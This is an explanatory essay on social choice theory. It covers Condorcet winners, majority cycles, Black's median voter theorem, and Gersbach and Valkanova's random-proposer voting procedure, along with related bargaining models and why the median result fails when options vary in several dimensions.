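# Condorcet winners in sequential pairwise votes with random proposers, on one dimension and on several

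## Pairwise votes, Condorcet winners and the median voter

Committees, parliaments and online communities often have to choose from a large number of options: a budget, a tax rate, the wording of a rule. Nobody can rank thousands of possible budgets on a ballot, so many of these bodies vote on two options at a time. A member makes a proposal, the others vote between it and the current option, and the winner faces the next proposal. Social choice theorists, who study how groups turn individual preferences into a decision, usually judge such a procedure by whether it ends at the option that would beat every other option in a pairwise vote. Whether it does depends on what members want, how they vote and who makes the proposals. Gersbach and Valkanova (2024), in *Voting with Random Proposers*, suggest choosing the proposers by lottery among the members.

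In a pairwise majority vote, voters choose between two options, and the one with more supporters wins. To rule out ties, we assume for now that the number of voters is odd, that they all vote, and that none is indifferent between two options. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a pairwise majority vote. It is named after the eighteenth-century French philosopher who proposed judging options this way. There can be at most one Condorcet winner, since two would have to beat each other.

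A Condorcet winner can be the option with the fewest first-choice votes. *Complexities of Majority Voting* (Miller 2015) gives an example with 100 voters and three British parties. Labour is the first choice of 46 voters, the Conservatives of 34 and the Liberals of 20. The Labour and Conservative voters all rank the Liberals second, so the Liberals are the Condorcet winner, beating the Conservatives by 66 to 34 and Labour by 54 to 46.

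### Cycles and the order of votes

Some groups have no Condorcet winner at all. Three voters and three options are enough:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First choice | A | B | C |
| Second choice | B | C | A |
| Third choice | C | A | B |

A beats B because voters 1 and 3 prefer it. B beats C with the support of voters 1 and 2, and C beats A with the support of voters 2 and 3. This is a majority cycle, in which each option beats the next and the last beats the first. The majority has no consistent ranking even though every voter does, because a different pair of voters makes up the majority each time.

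How often this happens depends on how opinions arise. Three voters can rank three options in 216 combinations, and Miller counts 12 (about 5.6 percent) that leave the group without a Condorcet winner. If a very large number of voters rank the options at random, the figure is about 9 percent for three options, about half for 11 and about 85 percent for 50. Miller treats random rankings as a worst case because real opinions usually have some structure, and even a slight tendency for people to line up along one scale makes cycles much rarer.

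Now suppose that the three voters use a sequential pairwise procedure, a series of majority votes between two options in which each winner becomes the status quo that the next proposal must beat. Suppose also that they vote sincerely, each choosing the option he or she prefers in each vote. If the first vote is A against B, A wins, and then C beats A. If the first vote is B against C, B wins, and then A beats B. If the first vote is C against A, C wins, and then B beats C. In each case the option that enters last wins, because the winner of the first vote then faces the one option that beats it.

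The voters would have no way of noticing this cycle, because the procedure ends after two votes and they never vote on B against C. A committee that has seen A beat B and C beat A could easily conclude that the majority wants C, even though B would beat C if the committee voted on that pair.

Voters who know the order of votes can do better than vote sincerely. Sophisticated voting means voting for the option that leads to the better expected final outcome, as if one's own vote decided the result. The "as if" matters in large groups, where a single ballot almost never changes the result and any vote would otherwise be as good as any other. Suppose A faces B first and the winner faces C. Voter 1 likes A best, but can see that A would lose to C, which voter 1 likes least, while B would beat C. Voter 1 therefore votes for B, which wins the first vote with the support of voters 1 and 2 and then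 beats C. Sincere voting would have produced C. In the last vote of any such series, sincere and sophisticated voting are the same because there are no later votes to consider.

### Black's median result

In 1948 the economist Duncan Black published the best-known condition that rules out cycles. It concerns options that lie along a single line, such as amounts of money or positions between left and right. The policy space is the set of possible options, pictured as points on a line, in a plane or in more dimensions. A person's ideal point is his or her favourite option; on a line it is also called the peak. A person has single-peaked preferences if, on each side of the peak, he or she likes options less the further they lie from it. The definition only compares options on the same side, so somebody whose peak is 5 must prefer 6 to 7 and 4 to 3, but may rank 3 and 6 either way.

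Black showed that if the number of voters is odd and all of them have single-peaked preferences, the median peak, *m*, is the Condorcet winner. In a vote between *m* and any option *x* to its right, everyone whose peak is at *m* or to its left votes for *m*, because *x* is farther from their peak in the same direction. With *n* voters, there are at least (*n* + 1)/2 such people, a majority. If *x* lies to the left of *m*, the same argument applies to everyone whose peak is at *m* or to its right, so *m* beats every other option.

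For example, a committee of five must decide how many million, from 0 to 10, to spend on road repairs. The members' peaks are 1, 3, 4, 8 and 9, and each member prefers the option closer to his or her peak. The median peak is 4 and the average is 5. In a pairwise vote, 4 beats 5 by three votes to two, with the support of the members at 1, 3 and 4. It also beats 3 by three to two, with the support of the members at 4, 8 and 9. If the member at 9 wanted 10 instead, the average would rise but the median would still be 4.

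Suppose the status quo is 9 and somebody proposes 3. The members at 1, 3 and 4 are closer to 3 than to 9, so it passes. A proposal of 8 then fails against 3. A proposal of 4 passes, and after that no proposal can succeed. If someone had proposed 4 at the start, the committee would have reached the same outcome sooner. The order of votes, which determined the outcome in the cycle, does not affect it here as long as 4 is proposed at some point.

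The result has limits. With an even number of voters, the two middle peaks may differ, and then there may be no strict Condorcet winner, only options that nothing beats. With peaks at 1, 3, 4 and 8, for example, 3 and 4 tie. This is a minor problem. A much more serious one is that the result does not extend to choices that differ in more than one dimension, as Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) point out at the start of *Aggregation and Social Choice*, their own attempt to find a substitute.

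### Who proposes

Black's theorem is about which option would win if it came to a vote, not how options come to a vote. Black explicitly set that second question aside. "We do not inquire into the genesis of the motions", he wrote, in a passage that the forum post *Original median voter theorem paper, Duncan Black in 1948* reproduces. This is a reasonable simplification for a committee with a handful of motions already proposed, but it leaves a large gap when the options are all the points on a line and only a few of them will ever come to a vote.

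When majority preferences form a cycle, a chair who chooses the proposals and knows the members' preferences can pick the outcome by picking the order, at least if the members vote sincerely. A chair has power even when the options lie on a line. In the road committee example, with a status quo of 0, a chair whose peak is 8 can propose 7.9. The member at 4 is 4 away from the status quo and 3.9 away from the proposal, and so votes for it along with the members at 8 and 9. The chair then closes the meeting before the committee can vote on 4, the Condorcet winner, which would have beaten 7.9.

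A random device could instead pick the proposals from the policy space, which would remove the chair's influence. On the road committee's line, each successful proposal is closer to the median, 4, than the one before, because the option the median member prefers wins. But a random point on a continuous line will practically never be exactly 4.

The group could also draw members at random to make proposals. If each member proposed their own peak, the road committee's median would have a one in five chance of being proposed in any round, and about a 67 percent chance of being proposed within five rounds. In a group of 101 people with 101 different peaks, the chance within five rounds would be about 5 percent. Random proposers therefore seem a poor way to find the Condorcet winner unless members have a reason to propose something other than their own peak. Most members have such a reason in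 Gersbach and Valkanova's procedure, where only the winner of the final round takes effect.

So a sequential pairwise procedure can be relied on only when a Condorcet winner exists, somebody proposes it (unless it is already the status quo), and it survives the votes that follow.

A Condorcet winner need not be anyone's favourite. We can see this by adding an option D that everybody ranks second to the earlier three-voter cycle, as in one of Miller's examples. The rankings, from best to worst, are now A, D, B, C for voter 1; B, D, C, A for voter 2; and C, D, A, B for voter 3. D beats each of the others by two votes to one, so it is the Condorcet winner despite the cycle among A, B and C. But no voter ranks D first, so it will never be proposed if people only propose their favourites.

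### Survival

Under sincere voting, the Condorcet winner replaces the status quo once somebody proposes it, because it beats every other alternative in a pairwise vote. It then survives every later challenge for the same reason. This assumes that the same people keep voting and don't change their minds between rounds, but it does not depend on the number of dimensions or on who makes the proposals.

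Sophisticated voters choose between the final outcomes to which the two options on the ballot would lead. If everyone knows the full list of proposals and the order in which they will come, a Condorcet winner on the list is still the final outcome. Miller shows this by working backwards from the last vote. At each step, one outcome can displace another only by beating it, and nothing beats the Condorcet winner.

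That reasoning fails when voters don't know who will propose next. Letting an option through may then lead to any of several outcomes, each with some probability. A Condorcet winner beats every other option, but it can lose to a lottery over options, as in the example with D.

Suppose D is the status quo, voter 1 proposes A, and one more round will follow with a proposer drawn at random from the three voters. If D wins this vote, it also wins the last one, so a vote for D is a vote for a certain outcome. If A wins, the final outcome depends on the draw. Voter 1 would keep A. Voter 2 would like B, but B loses to A, so voter 2 would propose D, which beats A. Voter 3 would propose C, which also beats A. A vote for A is therefore a vote for a lottery in which A, C and D each have a one-in-three chance.

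Suppose each voter values the first choice at 1, the second at 0.4, the third at 0.2 and the last at 0. D is worth 0.4 to everyone. The lottery is worth about 0.47 to voter 1, 0.2 to voter 2 and about 0.53 to voter 3. Voters 1 and 3 therefore vote for A, and D, the Condorcet winner, loses by two votes to one. Voter 3 prefers D to A, but votes for A only for the chance of getting C later.

If the voters valued their second choice at 0.6 instead of 0.4, voters 1 and 2 would prefer the certainty of D and it would survive. So under sophisticated voting with random proposers, one has to prove survival case by case, from assumptions about how strongly voters feel and how their ideal points are spread. Gersbach and Valkanova prove it for voters on a line. Their voters dislike an outcome in proportion to the square of its distance from their ideal point, which makes gambles unattractive. Under some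 further conditions on the spread of ideal points, a majority always at least weakly prefers the certain median to the lottery that would follow from rejecting it.

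## Why random proposers on a line propose the median

Someone who makes a proposal partway through a series of votes has to think about who might propose next. A member far to the left may get a left-wing proposal through, but the next proposer may come from the right and replace it with something much worse for that member. If the member proposes the median instead, the next proposer cannot replace it, because the median beats every other option. Gersbach and Valkanova built Voting with Random Proposers (VRP) on this incentive, and most of their analysis is about which members prefer proposing the median to risking a worse replacement.

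In the version of August 2026, the options are the points from 0 to 1. The model treats voters as a continuum, so no single person changes the totals. *F*(*v*) is the share of voters whose peak is at *v* or below, and the median *m* is the point where *F*(*m*) = 1/2. Everyone knows *F*, but nobody knows anyone else's peak. A person with peak *θ* suffers a loss of (*x* − *θ*)² from outcome *x*. There are *T* rounds, and everyone knows *T* from the start. In each round, a lottery picks a proposer from the population, the proposer names any point, and everyone votes between that point and the status quo. Ties go to the proposal. Only the winner of round *T* takes effect.

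To find out what people do in such a game, one starts at the end and works backwards.

### The last round

Round *T* is the final vote, so everyone votes sincerely and the option closer to the median wins. If the status quo is *q*, the proposals that can pass are those between *q* and 2*m* − *q*, its mirror image across the median *m* (or the end of the line, if the mirror image would lie beyond it). The last proposer picks the point in this range closest to their own peak.

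Suppose the median is 0.5 and the status quo is 0.3, so that anything from 0.3 to 0.7 can pass. A last proposer with a peak at 0.6 proposes 0.6 and gets it. One with a peak at 0.9 would lose by proposing 0.9, so they propose 0.7, which ties with the status quo and passes. One with a peak at 0.1 can do no better than keep 0.3. The last proposer can get any point on the line if the status quo is 0 or 1, but can change nothing if it is 0.5.

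### One round earlier

The proposer in round *T* − 1 therefore decides how much choice to leave the last proposer. Take a group whose peaks are spread evenly along the line, so that *F*(*v*) = *v* and the median is 0.5, and suppose the status quo is 0. A proposer with a peak at 0 could leave it there. The last proposer, drawn at random, would then choose his or her own peak. The expected loss to the person at 0 would be the average of *v*² over the line, which is 1/3. Proposing the median gives a sure loss of 0.5², or 1/4.

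The average outcome is 0.5 either way. The expected losses differ by 1/12, the variance of the gamble, because the expected squared loss is the loss at the average outcome plus the variance. A compromise does not help much. If the person at 0 proposes 0.3, the last proposer can choose anything from 0.3 to 0.7, and the expected loss is about 0.28.

The same reasoning applies to everyone in any group whose peaks are symmetric around the median. If a proposer leaves the next one any room, the final outcome is as likely to fall a given distance to the right of the median as to the left, so leaving room adds variance without changing the average. Polarisation makes the median more attractive, because having more people at the two ends increases this variance and therefore how much a proposer stands to lose by leaving room. Gersbach and Valkanova also note that polarised groups are no obstacle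 as long as the two sides are sufficiently balanced.

If the group is not symmetric, the average outcome can lean to one side, and people on that side may like the gamble. Let *X* be the final outcome when the last proposer can choose any point within a distance *h* of the median. For a person with peak *θ*,

loss from the gamble − loss from the median = E[(*X* − *m*)²] − 2(*θ* − *m*) · E[*X* − *m*],

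where E stands for the average. The first term is the cost of uncertainty and is the same for everybody. The second is the benefit of the lean, which grows with the distance between *θ* and the median and is negative for people on the wrong side. So the proposers to worry about are the ones well out on the side towards which the outcome leans.

### The two theorems

Gersbach and Valkanova define a lower threshold, *L*, and an upper threshold, *U*, beyond which people prefer to propose their own peak. When the median is above 1/2, *U* is 1, and *L* is the peak of a person who is indifferent between the gamble and the median:

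∫ from *L* to 1 of (*v* − *L*)² *f*(*v*) d*v* = (*m* − *L*)²,

where *f* is the density of peaks. The left side is the person's expected loss from proposing *L*, after which the last proposer can have any point from *L* to 1. If even the person at 0 prefers the median, *L* is 0. When the median is below 1/2, everything is the other way round, with *L* at 0 and *U* marking off the tail on the right.

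The theorems need two assumptions about the spread of peaks. Let *H* be the distance from the median to the nearer end of the line. Assumption 1 is that

∫ from 0 to *H* of [1 − *F*(*m* + *r*) − *F*(*m* − *r*)] d*r*

is zero or negative if the median is above 1/2, and zero or positive otherwise. This integral is the average lean, E[*X* − *m*], when the last proposer can go up to *H* in either direction. So Assumption 1 requires the outcome to lean towards the end of the line that is further from the median, if it leans at all. It also implies that the mean peak is no higher than the median when the median is above 1/2, and no lower when it is below.

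Assumption 2 is that for everyone between *L* and *U*, and for every *h* up to *H*, the cost of uncertainty is at least as large as the benefit of the lean:

E[(*X* − *m*)²] ≥ 2(*θ* − *m*) · E[*X* − *m*].

By Theorem 1, under these two assumptions, in every round but the last the proposer names the median unless the status quo and the proposer's own peak both lie below *L* or both lie above *U*. In those cases, the proposer names his or her own peak. The positions of the status quo and the peak both matter because no proposal below *L* can beat a status quo that is closer to the median.

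The rule is the same in round 1 as in round *T* − 1. Suppose *L* is above 0 and a proposer with a peak below *L* gets a proposal through with three rounds to go. If the next proposer has a peak above *L*, that person proposes the median, and the earlier proposal makes no difference. The earlier proposal matters only if the next proposer also has a peak below *L*, which happens with probability *F*(*L*). The proposer therefore faces the same comparison as in round *T* − 1, except that both sides are multiplied by a positive probability, which does not change which is larger.

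Theorem 2 gives the chance of success. If the median is above 1/2 and the first status quo is below *L*, the Condorcet winner is the final outcome with probability

1 − *F*(*L*)^(*T* − 1).

The draws are independent, and the procedure fails only if all of the first *T* − 1 proposers come from the tail below *L*. For a median below 1/2 and a status quo above *U*, the procedure succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *F*(*U*))^(*T* − 1). If the first status quo is between the thresholds, any first proposer will propose the median, and two rounds are enough.

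Two rounds are also enough from any status quo under Assumption 3, which for a median of at least 1/2 is

Var(*θ*) ≥ *m*² − E(*θ*)².

For a median below 1/2, the condition is Var(*θ*) ≥ (1 − *m*)² − (1 − E(*θ*))². Since Var(*θ*) + E(*θ*)² is the average of *θ*², the first version only requires that the person at 0 does not prefer a random member's peak to the median. If that person prefers the median, so does everyone else. The condition always holds when the mean and the median are equal.

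Gersbach and Valkanova also find that the chance of reaching the Condorcet winner in six rounds is over 96.8 percent for any *F*. *L* lies below the median, so fewer than half of the voters can be in the tail. Somebody might propose the median in five of the six rounds, and the chance that all five proposers come from the tail is below (1/2)⁵, or about 3.1 percent. This worst-case bound still relies on Assumptions 1 and 2.

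### A skewed group

Now suppose that *F*(*v*) = *v*³, so that most people have peaks near 1 and only one in eight has a peak between 0 and 0.5. The median is the cube root of 1/2, about 0.794, and the mean is 0.75.

The person at 0 expects a loss of 0.6 from the peak of a random member and 0.63 from the median, so they prefer the gamble. The median is so far away that the other end of the line is not much worse, and the next proposer may also come from the tail. Assumptions 1 and 2 hold, but Assumption 3 fails because the variance is 0.0375 and would have to be at least 0.067.

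To find *L*, we can work out the integral and cancel *L*² on both sides, which leaves

0.6 − 1.5*L* − 0.1*L*⁵ = *m*² − 2*mL*.

The solution is about 0.349, and 0.349³ of the voters, or 4.2 percent, have peaks below that. If the status quo is also below 0.349, the procedure therefore misses the Condorcet winner 4.2 percent of the time with two rounds and 0.18 percent with three. If the status quo is above 0.349, it never misses.

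Missing the median also does limited harm in this group. The last proposer can then get almost any outcome, so the result is roughly a random member's peak, which is about 0.15 from the median on average.

### A group that breaks Assumption 2

Some ordinary groups violate Assumption 2. Suppose half of the voters form a bloc with peaks spread evenly from 0.6 to 0.7, and the other half have peaks spread evenly from 0 to 0.6. The median is 0.6, at the edge of the bloc, and Assumption 1 holds.

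Suppose a person with a peak at 0.4 proposes in the first of two rounds, and the status quo is 0. If the median, 0.6, passes, the person's loss is 0.2², or 0.04. If 0.4 passes instead, the last proposer can choose anything from 0.4 to 0.8. With probability 1/3, the last proposer has a peak below 0.4 and has to leave the status quo at 0.4, which is the person's ideal outcome. With probability 1/2, the last proposer is from the bloc and the outcome is between 0.6 and 0.7, which is only slightly worse for the person than the median. The expected loss from proposing 0.4 is about 0.034, so the person proposes 0.4 rather than the median.

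The same is true of everyone with a peak below about 0.465, who make up 39 percent of the group. Two rounds then miss the Condorcet winner 39 percent of the time from a status quo of 0. This happens because the bloc can only pull the outcome slightly past the median, so it poses little risk, while the scattered half pulls the outcome strongly the other way.

This case also explains why the August 2026 version adds Assumption 2, which was not in the October 2025 version. In the earlier version, Gersbach and Valkanova found that the median satisfies the first-order condition for a best proposal, meaning that a very small move away from it brings no first-order gain. They concluded that everyone with a peak anywhere near the median would propose it. A person at 0.4 in the group above is a counterexample, because they gain from a larger move. The later version compares the median directly with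 every other proposal and adds the assumption needed for the median to be the best one.

### Proposers who name their own peaks

Even if proposers are not strategic, the winner is likely to be near the median after many rounds. Suppose that peaks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the status quo starts at one end, voters are sincere, and every proposer names their own peak. A proposal passes if it is closer to the median than the current status quo is, so after *T* rounds the winner is the closest of *T* random peaks. Each peak's distance from the median is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1/2, so the smallest of *T* such distances averages 1/(2(*T* + 1)).

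| Rounds | Average distance from the median, own-peak proposers | Strategic proposers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.071 | 0 |
| 24 | 0.020 | 0 |

Naive proposers get closer to the median, but slowly, and they practically never reach it. With a single round, strategic proposers do no better, because they have no later round to plan for.

Mixing strategic proposers with proposers who name their own peaks is more of a problem than the table suggests. Suppose there are two rounds, the status quo is 0, and the first proposer has a peak at 0 and expects the second to name his or her own peak. The first proposer should then propose about 0.31. A second proposer with a peak at 0.9 will name 0.9 and lose, whereas a strategic one would have proposed 0.69 and won. The first proposer's expected loss is about 0.16, compared with 0.25 from proposing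 the median. People propose the median because they expect later proposers to act strategically, and many of them will not propose it if they expect later proposers to name their own peaks.

### Votes against one's own preference

Voters must also support the median when somebody proposes it. Suppose peaks are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and somebody proposes 0.5 against a status quo of 0 with one round to go. Under sincere voting, everyone with a peak above 0.25 supports the proposal, so it passes with 75 percent. Under sophisticated voting, it passes unanimously. Even the voter at 0, whose favourite option is the status quo, prefers the certain median to the gamble that follows if the status quo survives.

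Gersbach and Valkanova prove in the August 2026 version that, given the proposals in Theorem 1, the same option wins in every round whether voters are sincere or sophisticated. The voters who support it differ between the two cases. The result matters in practice because real voters are probably a mixture, and because sincere voting requires very little of them.

Earlier versions made a stronger claim. In the first, circulated in October 2024 with the subtitle *Two Rounds Suffice*, Gersbach and Valkanova described truthful voting as a weakly dominant strategy and the procedure as strategy-proof, meaning that nobody could ever gain by voting against their preference between the two options on the ballot. The October 2025 version, by then subtitled *Two Rounds May Suffice*, repeated the claim. But if the person at 0 cast the deciding vote between 0 and 0.5, voting truthfully for 0 would raise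 that person's expected loss from 1/4 to 1/3. The 2026 version drops strategy-proofness and claims only that the winners are the same, which is enough for the result.

### If nobody knows where the median is

The model's proposers can name the median because they know *F*, but in a real group they would have to guess. Gersbach and Valkanova reply that proposers who didn't believe they were in the tail would propose their best guess of the Condorcet winner, and that the winning proposals would still converge to it, possibly over more rounds. They don't prove this, but part of it is easy to support. If voters are sincere, the last proposer can never move the outcome further from the median than the status quo is, so the final outcome is at least as close to the median as the best earlier guess. If five people each miss the median by a random amount of up to 0.1, the best of their guesses misses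 by less than 0.02 on average.

Voters need less information than proposers. *Voting with Interdependent Values*, by Gershkov, Kleiner and colleagues (2022), describes an earlier result by Kleiner and Moldovanu for sequences of votes fixed in advance. If preferences are single-peaked and each vote divides the remaining options without leaving gaps (if 2 and 4 are in the same subset, so is 3), sincere voting is an equilibrium whatever voters believe about each other. The result doesn't apply directly to VRP, because its proposals aren't fixed in advance, but in VRP's last round a voter also only needs to know which of two options he or she prefers.

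That assumes people know what they want before they vote. Gershkov and colleagues study voters who learn from one another. Each person in their model gets a signal pointing left or right, and their ideal point is a weighted average of that signal and the mean of everyone else's. People learn something about the others' signals from a close vote, which moves their own ideal points. Procedures that all lead to the Condorcet winner when ideal points are fixed now lead to different outcomes. One procedure that still works is to vote each time between the two most extreme remaining options and publish the tallies, so that people learn about both sides. Other orders can fail, and if signals come in more than two strengths, no procedure can reliably find the option that would win if everyone knew all the signals. Random proposals follow no set order, so there is little reason to expect VRP to do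 well in a group whose members are still making up their minds.

### Small groups

Gersbach and Valkanova use a continuum of voters mostly for tractability, and have them behave as if their number were finite. The road committee shows what can happen in a small group. Its members have peaks at 1, 3, 4, 8 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose their losses are squared distances, there are two rounds, the status quo is 10, and each member has a one-in-five chance of proposing in each round.

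The member at 9 has the most reason not to propose the median, 4. If 10 or 9 is the status quo in the last round, each member can get his or her own peak passed if chosen to propose, so the member at 9 has an expected loss of (64 + 36 + 25 + 1 + 0)/5 = 25.2. The median gives this member a loss of 25, which is slightly better, and the other four members prefer the median by larger margins. Whoever is chosen to propose in the first round therefore proposes the median.

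The margin is so small that changing one member's peak can reverse it. If the member at 9 wanted 10 instead, that member's average loss would be 34 from leaving 10 in place and 36 from the median, so the member would propose 10. With two rounds, the procedure would miss the median if this member proposed first, a one-in-five chance, and someone other than the median member proposed last, a four-in-five chance. The median member could still get 4 passed in the last round. The procedure would therefore miss the median 16 percent of the time with two rounds and 3.2 percent with three. The formula from Theorem 2 would give 20 and 4 percent, because in a continuum the last proposer practically never has a peak exactly at the median. In a small committee, the share of members who hold out can also jump by 20 percentage points when one member changes their mind.

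A general proof for finite groups is harder, and Gersbach (2025) notes in *Propose or Vote* that extending the VRP result to them requires an adjustment and some technical assumptions. He proposes a different procedure for such groups, in which members first choose between the right to propose and the right to vote, and the voters then decide between two proposals drawn at random. With an odd number of members, there is an equilibrium in which only the median member gives up the vote, proposes his or her own peak and gets it without opposition. The other members keep their votes because they would gain little by giving them up to propose.

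With an even number of members, the procedure can select an extreme position. Gersbach gives an example with members at −4, −3, 3 and 4, in which it is also an equilibrium for the two at the ends to propose and the two in the middle to vote. The vote is tied, and a coin toss picks one of the extremes. He fixes this by adding an artificial voter to make the number odd.

### The shape of the loss

The assumption of squared loss matters much more than the number of voters. Suppose that in the evenly spread group, the loss from an outcome at distance *d* is *d* to the power *k*. For the person at 0, the expected loss is then 1/(*k* + 1) from the gamble and (1/2)^*k* from the median. With *k* = 2, these are 1/3 and 1/4, so the person prefers the median. With *k* = 1, where the loss is the distance itself, both are 1/2 and the person is indifferent. With *k* = 1/2, they are about 0.67 and 0.71,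 so the person prefers the gamble.

Everyone else is in the same position as the person at 0. If a proposer to the left of the median wins the vote for their own peak, the final outcome will be at that peak or to its right, and 0.5 on average. With *k* = 1, the proposer's expected loss is therefore the same as the loss from the median. With any smaller *k*, every proposer except the one at the median would rather gamble.

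The result requires that people mind a second step away from their peak more than the first. This is plausible for a budget or a tax rate, where a large error can do serious damage. It is less plausible for someone who regards anything short of a total ban as a defeat. They see the median and the far end of the line as almost equally bad, so they would risk the far end for a small chance of getting the ban.

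### A fixed end

Everyone in the model also knows which round is the last. Suppose instead that the meeting has a 10 percent chance of ending after each round. The status quo is 0, peaks are spread evenly, and the person whose peak is at 0 expects everyone else to propose the median. If this person proposes the median too, he or she loses 0.25. If this person leaves 0 in place, there is a 10 percent chance of no loss and a 90 percent chance that the next proposer brings in the median, so the expected loss is 0.225. Leaving 0 in place is therefore better for this person, so everyone proposing the median cannot be an equilibrium.

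Under VRP nobody can do this, because a proposal that passes before the last round takes effect only if it survives the remaining rounds. A group that used VRP but let its chair close the meeting early would lose this protection and give the chair back some of the power that the lottery was supposed to remove.

### Bargaining that ends when a proposal passes

Economists had studied random proposers on a line long before VRP, mostly in a game that ends differently. A lottery picks a proposer, and the group votes on the proposal. If it passes, it takes effect and the game ends. If it fails, the status quo stays for another period and a new lottery picks the next proposer. Banks and Duggan (2000), in *A Bargaining Model of Collective Choice*, studied this game's stationary equilibria, in which people's strategies do not depend on what has happened before. They connected the outcomes on a line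 to the core, the set of options that no majority would want to replace. On a line, the core is just the median.

Cho and Duggan (2007), in *Bargaining Foundations of the Median Voter Theorem*, removed the restriction to stationary strategies. They show that as members become very patient, every proposal that can pass in any pure-strategy subgame perfect equilibrium gets arbitrarily close to the median. Members may have any strictly concave utility function, and their chances of proposing may differ and depend on past votes, as long as no one's chance ever gets close to zero.

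The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that proposals well away from the median could pass, and take the leftmost and the rightmost of them. A majority weakly prefers one of the two, say the left one. For the right one to pass, at least one member of that majority has to accept it, although it is the worst outcome for this member that could pass. But a patient member loses almost nothing by rejecting it, and always has some chance of being the next proposer and proposing the median, which is strictly better. So the member would reject it.

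Moderation comes from the voters in this game, who can afford to wait. In VRP it comes from the proposers, who are afraid of what comes next. Another difference is that in bargaining the outcome only approaches the median. Consider three members at 0, 0.5 and 1 with squared losses and a status quo of 0, and suppose that each period counts for 90 percent as much as the one before. In a stationary equilibrium, the member in the middle accepts anything within a distance *a* of 0.5, where

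*a*² = 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × (2/3)*a*².

The right side is this member's expected loss from waiting, which comes from one more period of the status quo and then a two-in-three chance that another member proposes something at distance *a*. The solution is *a* = 0.25, so the outcome is 0.25 when the lottery picks the member at 0 and 0.75 when it picks the member at 1. If each period counts for 99 percent as much as the one before, *a* is still about 0.09. Under VRP with two rounds, all three members would propose 0.5 in the first round.

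Cho and Duggan also point out how much their result depends on the alternatives lying on a line. When at least three very patient members divide a sum of money in the same kind of game, any division can be the outcome of a subgame perfect equilibrium.

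## Why the median argument fails on several dimensions

Dividing money among three people is a choice on two dimensions, because the first two shares determine the third. If each member wants only more money for themselves, there is no Condorcet winner, because any two members can gain by taking money from the third if the third has any. For example, an equal split loses to half each for members 1 and 2. That division loses to 70 percent for member 1 and 30 percent for member 3, which loses to the equal split.

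Dividing money is an extreme case because one person's gain is another's loss. But majority cycles also arise when people have moderate preferences with a single peak on every dimension.

### Two budgets

Suppose a committee of three sets the budgets for roads and parks, and writes each proposal as a pair of changes from last year, in millions. Member 1's ideal point is (−15, −9), meaning 15 million less for roads and 9 million less for parks. Member 2's is (0, 17) and member 3's is (15, −9). The members have Euclidean preferences, so each prefers the option with the shorter straight-line distance to their ideal point.

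If the committee voted on one budget and held the other fixed, preferences would be single-peaked and Black's theorem would apply. The median is 0 for roads and −9 for parks, but the combined point (0, −9) is not a Condorcet winner because it loses to (−3, −5). The table gives squared distances, which rank the options in the same order as distances.

| Option | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
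| (0, −9) | 225 | 676 | 225 |
| (−3, −5) | 160 | 493 | 340 |
| (2, −4) | 314 | 445 | 194 |
| (2, −9) | 289 | 680 | 169 |

Members 1 and 2 are both closer to (−3, −5) than to (0, −9). Moving from (0, −9) to (−3, −5) cuts spending on roads by 3 and raises spending on parks by 4. Either change alone would fail by two votes to one, because only member 1 wants to spend less on roads and only member 2 wants to spend more on parks. Together they pass, because members 1 and 2 each gain more from one change than they lose from the other. No such deal is possible on a line, where a proposal can move the outcome in only one direction.

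The committee's majority votes can also form a cycle. Members 1 and 2 vote for (−3, −5) over (2, −9), members 2 and 3 vote for (2, −4) over (−3, −5), and members 1 and 3 vote for (2, −9) over (2, −4). The pair of medians, (0, −9), is part of a longer cycle, since it beats (2, −9) but loses to (−3, −5).

### A median in every direction

Every option this committee could choose, including any compromise, loses to some other option. With Euclidean preferences, a point is unbeaten if and only if every line through it is a median line, meaning that at most half of the ideal points lie strictly on either side of the line. The textbook chapter *Collective choice with known preferences* gives a short proof.

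Let *x* be a point that meets the condition and *y* any rival. Draw the line through *x* perpendicular to the segment from *x* to *y*. At least half of the ideal points lie on this line or on the side away from *y*, and those voters are closer to *x* than to *y*, so *y* cannot get a majority. Suppose instead that some line through *x* has more than half of the ideal points strictly on one side. Move *x* perpendicular to the line towards that side, by no more than the distance from the line to the nearest of those points. Those voters are closer to the new point than to *x*, so the new point beats *x*.

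In the committee, the horizontal and vertical lines through (0, −9) are both median lines, but some tilted lines through that point are not. Measured from (0, −9) in the direction of (−3, −5), the ideal points of members 1, 2 and 3 lie at 9, 20.8 and −9. The median is 9, so a majority wants to move that way. Black's argument still settles any single vote. If we project the ideal points onto the line through the two options, the option closer to the median on that line wins. But the median usually changes with the direction of the line. In 1972, Davis, DeGroot and Hinich described the exception, a point that is the median in all directions.

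With an odd number of voters, such a point has to be somebody's ideal point. Otherwise we could draw a line through it that misses every ideal point, and an odd number of points cannot split evenly between the two sides. In Grofman and Feld's statement of the theorem, a majority winner exists only if some voter has an ideal point through which every line is a median line. None of the three committee members' ideal points qualifies, because we can draw a line through any corner of a triangle that leaves the other two corners on the same side. The same is true of any three voters whose ideal points do not lie on one line.

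If a group with an odd number of members and Euclidean preferences has a Condorcet winner, at least one member would therefore propose it if chosen as proposer, even without a strategic reason to do so.

### Opposite pairs

The condition on lines also limits where the other voters' ideal points can be. If an odd group has one voter at the unbeaten point and a line rotates around that point, each other voter changes sides when the line passes their ideal point. To keep the balance, someone else has to change sides the other way at the same moment, so another ideal point must lie on the same line, in the opposite direction from the unbeaten point.

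The economist Charles Plott published a more general version in 1967. It requires only that preferences be smooth, so that at any point each voter has a direction in which they would most like to move. If the number of voters is odd and the unbeaten point is one voter's ideal, Plott's condition is that the others form pairs who want to move in exactly opposite directions, so that any small change one member of a pair wants, the other opposes. Matthews (1980), in *Pairwise Symmetry Conditions for Voting Equilibria*, found that similar pairings are necessary even at the edge of the set of feasible options, where some changes are impossible.

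The simplest way to meet the condition is central symmetry, where each ideal point has a match at equal distance on the opposite side of a common centre. Suppose five voters have ideal points at (0, 0), (−10, 0), (10, 0), (0, −10) and (0, 10). The centre beats every other point. It would still do so if the voter at (10, 0) moved to (30, 0), because only the directions of the ideal points from the centre matter. But if that voter moved to (10, 2), the proposal (−0.1, 1) would beat the centre by three votes to two, with the support of the voters at (−10, 0), (10, 2) and (0, 10). No other point could then be a Condorcet winner, since the other four ideal points are corners of the group, so a shift of 2 in one voter's ideal point would leave the group without one.

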